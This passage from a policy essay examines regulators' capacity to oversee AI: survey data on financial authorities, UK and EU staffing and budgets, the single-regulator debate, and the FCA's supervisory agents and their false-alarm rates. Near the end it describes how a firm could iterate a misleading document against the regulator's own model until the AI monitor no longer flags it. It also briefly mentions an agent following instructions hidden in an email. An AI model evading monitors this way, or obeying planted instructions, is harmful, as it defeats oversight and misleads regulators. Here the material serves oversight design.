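Inquiries usually follow failures whose victims know they have lost something and keep fighting. The mistaken grants in Philadelphia had no such victims. Agencies that listen to early complaints and repair their software within a week also rarely face an inquiry. To learn what these agencies do differently, researchers would have to take a random sample of complaint logs, follow each reported fault until someone fixed or dismissed it, and compare the agencies that found the cause with those that blamed the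 person who complained.

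## Surveys and audits: the capacity regulators have and what AI tools add

Tracing a complaint to its cause takes trained staff and records they can check. Most evidence on whether regulators have these comes from their own accounts. The broadest recent survey covers finance. *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, 2026) collected answers from 130 central banks and other financial authorities between October 2025 and January 2026. It also surveyed 352 financial firms and 146 companies that sell AI to such firms.

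### What financial regulators know

Each authority placed its own use of AI on a five-step scale. About one in five chose one of the top two steps, "scaling" and "transforming", compared with 40 percent of firms. Only two authorities chose "transforming". A third were running pilots, and the remaining 48 percent were exploring the idea or hardly using AI. In rich countries, 33 percent of authorities chose one of the top two steps, compared with 10 percent elsewhere.

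The researchers also asked what data authorities collect about AI in the firms they supervise. Between 114 and 119 authorities answered each of the questions below.

| Subject | Collect data now | Plan to within two years | No plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| How widely firms use AI | 24% | 34% | 43% |
| Firms' dependence on outside AI suppliers | 18% | 37% | 45% |
| Model risk, data quality and governance | 16% | 41% | 43% |
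| AI-related cyber risks and defences | 13% | 43% | 44% |
| Discrimination and systemic bias | 5% | 36% | 59% |
| AI systems that make markets move together | 5% | 37% | 57% |

Half of the authorities ranked algorithmic bias among the five biggest risks of AI in finance, but only 5 percent collect data on it. Sixty-five percent of firms said they don't monitor their models for bias. If a lender's model turns down too many applicants from one ethnic group, there may be no one at the lender or the regulator measuring it. A regulator that doesn't know which lenders use AI also can't compare the AI's decisions with those of human loan officers.

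The real figures may be lower still, because authorities volunteered for the survey, often through the organisers' own networks, and those with an interest in AI were probably more likely to answer. Nobody checked their answers independently. The survey is also almost no guide to the United States, because only two of the 130 authorities operate in North America.

Seventy-nine percent of authorities chose investment in supervisory tools and skills as a priority for overseeing AI. Nearly half named a lack of training or of talent as an obstacle to using AI themselves. Regulators benefit from larger budgets, so these answers are partly to be expected. But 44 percent of the firms they supervise also chose that investment, and firms have less reason to want a stronger regulator.

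### Budgets and staff

Britain has at least 13 regulators with some responsibility for AI, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told*. *Human rights and the regulation of AI* (2026) is the transcript of evidence that three of these regulators gave in February 2026 to the Joint Committee on Human Rights, a cross-party committee of MPs and peers.

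One witness was Mary-Ann Stephenson, who chairs the Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC). The EHRC enforces the Equality Act against employers and service providers, so it deals with discrimination by both managers and software. In 2012 the government set its budget at £17.1 million, then the minimum for its legal duties. The budget has not changed since, although Stephenson expected a small rise in the next financial year. She described the freeze as a 35 percent cut in real terms. The EHRC has also taken on new work, such as gender pay gap reporting. With a fixed budget, assigning more investigators to biased hiring programs leaves fewer to investigate biased managers.

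Ofcom, which regulates communications and online safety, is in a much better position. Andrew Breeze, one of its directors, told the committee that Ofcom had about 100 technology experts and about 60 experts in AI and machine learning. He considered the pace of AI development its biggest challenge, but thought it had the resources to cope. So the shortage is uneven across British regulators, and the one responsible for examining an AI system that discriminates may have the least money to do it.

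The European Commission's AI Office, which enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, reportedly had 125 staff in late 2025 and a target of 140. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) notes that they work in six units, only two of which are responsible for enforcing the rules on AI agents. The independent experts who led the drafting of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models wanted 100 people in the safety unit alone and 200 to implement the Act as a whole. Each member state also needs its own authority, and a German draft law proposed 100 posts for Germany's.

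Pay makes these posts hard to fill. Gardhouse and colleagues estimate that senior technical staff at the AI Office earn a base salary of $52,000 to $109,000, compared with $126,000 to $175,000 at the UK's AI Security Institute. The European offices of leading AI companies typically pay $241,000 to $422,000, excluding shares. The AI Office can't match the companies' pay, but it could get much closer to what the UK institute pays, since that is also a public body.

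Gardhouse and colleagues also compare the AI Office with METR, a private organisation that tests AI models and whose 30 employees mainly study risks from agents. They conclude that an office with 125 staff can hardly cover every kind of agent risk. The comparison is suggestive, but it leaves out an advantage regulators have. METR has to develop and run its own tests, while the AI Office can require developers to hand over their test results and explain them, though its staff must still be able to tell when an explanation is wrong.

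*Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations*, which draws on interviews with civil servants, concludes that when agencies use AI agents themselves, their existing difficulties in governing digital technology get worse. The study attributes these difficulties partly to how bureaucracies work, with rigid procedures, hierarchical responsibility, and a public that expects both openness and efficiency. More funding alone would not fix a rigid procedure, such as one that takes three months to approve a change the vendor makes in a day.

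### Reports that come before the agent starts work

Regulators also need information at the right time. A developer must notify the AI Office when it expects a model in training to cross the Act's threshold for systemic risk. Under the code of practice, it also submits a framework for managing the risks and, by the time of release, a report on that model. Companies must register high-risk systems in an EU database before putting them on the market. Most of the information therefore reaches regulators before anyone has used the system for real work.

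Gardhouse and colleagues argue that this works badly for agents, because an agent's risks depend on its tools, permissions and surroundings. Suppose a benefits office buys an agent to draft letters, and six months later connects it to the payment system and the office's email. The developer's report may still describe the model correctly, but it doesn't cover the possibility that the agent will send money to the wrong person or follow instructions that a fraudster has hidden in an email.

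Regulators get some information later, because companies have to report serious incidents if they can establish a causal link to the AI system. That link is difficult to establish when several companies contributed to the agent. The company that provides a high-risk system must then investigate, but the Act doesn't specifically require it to tell the regulator what it found.

Authorities can also demand documents, inspect premises without notice and, under certain conditions, read source code. These powers weaken the complaint about timing, but an authority can use them only if it has staff and some idea of where to look. Companies decide for themselves whether their systems count as high-risk, so the authority has to find those that chose wrongly. The decision is often hard. In an expert-led study of 106 uses of AI, nearly 40 percent did not fit clearly into any of the Act's categories.

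Under the Act, developers may specify oversight measures for the deployer, the office that uses the agent, to carry out. On Gardhouse and colleagues' reading, the Act doesn't clearly oblige the deployer to carry them out, although the deployer must suspend the system when a serious risk appears. An authority that checked only the developer's paperwork could therefore approve a control that no caseworker ever uses.

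Gardhouse and colleagues want regulators to monitor agents' behavior continuously and to pool what they learn in the AI Office or another central body. But a continuous feed from thousands of deployers would overwhelm 125 people. A more practical first step would be to require a short report whenever a deployer lets an agent do something new that it cannot undo, such as making payments. Regulators would then receive fewer reports, and would receive them when the risk changes.

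### One AI regulator or many sector regulators

The Joint Committee on Human Rights thinks Britain's arrangement has failed. Its September 2026 report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, says that many regulators deal with some of the harms of AI but nobody coordinates them, so some people who are harmed can't get redress. The committee also thinks the law lets powerful developers pass liability to the organisations that use their systems, which are often less able to find or prevent faults.

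The committee wants a law to create a single independent oversight body. This body would be the central contact for anyone worried about AI, set codes of practice and impose sanctions, according to ITPro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*. Current regulators can't test an AI system before its release or block one that is too dangerous. Developers deal with the AI Security Institute voluntarily, as the committee notes in *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks posed by AI* (2026).

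At the February hearing, Baroness Chakrabarti, a member of the committee, compared AI with medicines, another large industry that can do a great deal of good or harm, and said no developed country would do without a medicines regulator. Breeze replied that the central question was which comparison is right. He said that if AI is more like electricity, a general-purpose technology, it makes sense to leave most of it to the regulators of the sectors where it causes problems. He wanted any coordinating body to delegate matters within Ofcom's expertise to Ofcom.

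Stephenson's first request was funding for the existing regulators, including for joint work. She thought health care was well regulated and that social security had gaps. The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, told the inquiry that AI's challenges to privacy were complex but not "insurmountable under the current legislation" (quoted in Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI*). According to Computer Weekly, the witnesses favoured a coordinating body over a single super-regulator. Existing regulators have an interest in keeping their powers, but lawyers at the firm Brabners raised a similar objection after the report came out. Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor (2026), in *AI & Human Rights*, warn that a central body could apply the same rules to very different industries and know too little about how each one uses AI.

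Sector regulators have another advantage where people and AI systems do the same work, though neither side of this dispute has emphasized it. The FCA supervises both financial advisers and the software that gives advice, so it can compare them and notice when a firm relies on one to catch the other's mistakes. A separate AI regulator would supervise only the software. The Boeing 737 MAX crashes showed the danger of dividing supervision this way.

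The committee has the better argument about testing the models themselves. A language model with a hidden fault may be in use at a bank, a hospital and a benefits office at once, and 13 regulators would waste scarce specialists' time if each hired its own to look for the same fault. A central body could test models and share the results, while sector regulators decided how a bank or hospital may use the models. The central body would also need to take complaints from people who don't know which regulator is responsible.

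The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, Britain's existing forum for coordination, is too small for this. Its members are the FCA, Ofcom, the Information Commissioner's Office and the competition authority. The EHRC isn't a member, although it has taken part in a joint project on fairness in AI.

The government has not committed to an AI bill or a statutory oversight body and will keep the present framework under review, according to Society for Computers & Law's *This week's Tech-law round-up*. The prime minister has announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair (10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*). The committee may help ministers agree, but it does not give regulators more staff or the power to test a model.

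### The FCA's own agents

Regulators short of staff are turning to AI. The FCA plans to become what it calls an "agentic regulator", and one of its projects is a "market first responder" agent to supervise about 9,000 small firms that report their trades in wholesale markets. National Law Review reports that the FCA receives a billion rows of market data a day. The agent is supposed to detect signs of market abuse, such as insider trading, in these data sooner than the FCA can now.

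The FCA is also building AI tools to oversee about 60,000 law and accounting firms, whose anti-money-laundering controls it will start supervising in 2028. It already regulates the conduct of about 35,500 firms, according to PYMNTS's *Watchdogs Build Their Own Agents to Keep Up*. Spending just one day a year on each of the 60,000 new firms would take more than 270 supervisors working 220 days each. Without AI or some other way to choose which firms to examine, most would probably go years without anyone looking at them.

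An agent that searches trading data can cover people and programs together, since a misleading order looks much the same whichever placed it. If the data also identify the person or algorithm that made each decision, as European transaction reports do, the FCA could compare how often traders and algorithms cause trouble. Few other regulators have records that would allow this comparison.

The plans, as National Law Review describes them, don't specify who checks the agent's output. Jessica Rusu, the FCA's chief data, information and intelligence officer, said the aim was to free supervisors for more complex work. This suggests that people will handle the cases the agent flags, but leaves open whether anyone will look at the firms it doesn't flag, where its most serious mistakes would be.

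Parliament's human rights committee believes a human in the loop isn't enough if that person lacks the information or independence to examine an AI decision properly, according to Legal Cheek's *MPs call for new AI law to protect human rights* (2026). The same standard should apply to regulators. An FCA supervisor would need to see the trades behind a flag as well as the AI agent's summary of them. She would also need to be able to drop a case without having to give more justification than she would for pursuing it.

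### What the tools have achieved so far

Few measurements exist of what AI tools add to supervision. In the Cambridge survey, supervisors most commonly used AI to look for misconduct in markets. Of the 74 authorities to which this use was relevant, 31 percent had a pilot or a working system, but only 9 percent had fully deployed one. Sixty-three percent of authorities said they found it difficult to measure the value of AI. Britain's competition authority has a tool that scans public tenders for signs that bidders have secretly agreed on prices, and says such technology complements its ordinary legal and economic analysis. Counting the cartels the tool has found and the innocent bidders it has flagged would show how useful it is.

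The clearest number, a discouraging one, comes from a different kind of agency. Stephenson told the committee that the UK's tax authority, HMRC, had used AI to look for people who claimed child benefit after leaving the country. In 63 percent of the cases, the claimants had not permanently left. She blamed the data. Some people had flown out and come home over the land border between Ireland and Northern Ireland, which left no record of their return, and others had never taken their flight.

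A better model would not have solved this, because the journeys were missing from its data. HMRC needed to check an independent source, such as a school or doctor's record, before it treated anyone as a suspect. The figure comes from one witness at a hearing, who did not estimate how many wrongful claims the exercise stopped. An agency needs both numbers to judge whether the search was worthwhile.

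### How many false alarms are too many

A tool can be useful even if most of its flags are false alarms. Suppose 90 of the 9,000 small trading firms have a serious problem. An agent flags 80 percent of them, or 72, and also wrongly flags 5 percent of the other firms, or about 446. Only 14 percent of its 518 flags are right. But if supervisors visited 518 firms at random, they would expect to find about five with a serious problem. If they visited the flagged firms instead, they would find 72, about 14 times as many, though most visits would still turn up nothing.

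This advantage shrinks if the supervisors were already good at choosing whom to visit. Nobody would read a billion rows by hand, so the FCA should compare the agent with experienced staff who use ordinary software rather than with random visits.

An agent that checks firms every day also has to be far more accurate than one that checks them once a year. At the same 5 percent rate, it would raise about 446 false alarms a day. Even if it wrongly flagged only one sound firm in 1,000, it would raise about nine false alarms a day, or more than 2,200 over 250 trading days. Supervisors who repeatedly find nothing may start to dismiss flags without reading them, as nurses and security analysts have done with alarms.

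The FCA can reduce false alarms by making the agent flag only stronger evidence, but the agent will then miss more real misconduct. The Mills Review recommended that the FCA adopt AI agents for supervision and set these tolerances carefully, so that closer monitoring doesn't discourage reasonable risk-taking. The right setting depends on what happens after a flag. A trading firm that has to answer a few questions loses an afternoon, while a family may go without money it needs if an agency stops a benefit before checking. An agency should therefore accept more false alarms only where a human checks the evidence before anything happens to the person or firm flagged.

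### When regulator and firm use the same model

A regulator's agent may miss the same things as the firm it checks if both use the same model. In the Cambridge survey, 76 percent of financial firms and 48 percent of authorities used models from OpenAI, the most common supplier for both. If authorities and firms chose their suppliers independently, both would use OpenAI in more than a third of pairings between an authority and a firm. Two users of the same supplier may use different models, and two copies of one model can behave differently with different data and instructions. But the overlap is large enough for a regulator to ask each firm which model it uses.

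Suppose a bank's compliance agent misses 10 percent of suspicious payments, and the regulator's agent also misses 10 percent. If their mistakes are unrelated, about ten out of 1,000 suspicious payments get past both, but if they miss exactly the same ones, 100 do, and the second check adds nothing. The real number is probably somewhere in between. The regulator could estimate it by giving both agents the same set of planted cases and counting how many they both miss.

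A dishonest firm could also take advantage of the overlap. If it knows which model the regulator uses, it can buy access to the same one and rewrite a misleading document until the model no longer flags it. A regulator can make this harder by using several models and changing the questions it asks. It should also check the firm's documents against records that someone else keeps, such as an exchange's list of trades, which the firm can't change by rewording its own documents.

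Human inspectors also share some blind spots, but a regulator that uses both an AI agent and experienced staff is likely to miss less than one that relies on either alone.

### Another system to oversee

A regulator that uses an AI agent must also supervise it, which means testing each new version, investigating mistakes and deciding who is accountable for them. This work requires specialists who are already scarce, so a regulator with very few may have to take them away from examining firms. The agent adds capacity only if it saves more skilled staff time than supervising it takes.

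Human supervisors should also fully review a random sample of the firms that the agent has not flagged. If they reviewed 300 of these firms and found serious problems at three, they could estimate that the agent had missed serious problems at about 85 of the roughly 8,500 firms it had not flagged. These reviews would be the easiest task to cut in a busy year, since most would find nothing wrong, so the FCA would have to protect the time for them.

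A firm that faces action is also entitled to a reason. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance suggests that few authorities use AI to decide on licences partly because a firm may challenge a refusal and the most accurate models can be the hardest to explain. Its report also summarises work by the World Bank, which recommends that supervisors make the final decision whenever AI helps them and be able to explain it. A supervisor meets that standard if she can defend the decision using the firm's own records, without mentioning the AI agent's score.

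The FCA will have a good opportunity to measure whether its tools work when the 60,000 law and accounting firms arrive in 2028. It could randomly split the firms into two halves, then use the tools to choose which firms to visit in one half and let experienced staff choose in the other. After a year, it could compare the number of confirmed problems per day of supervisors' time, including the days spent testing the tools. It should also visit a small random sample of firms in each half, because otherwise a method that always missed the same kind of firm would look better than it was.
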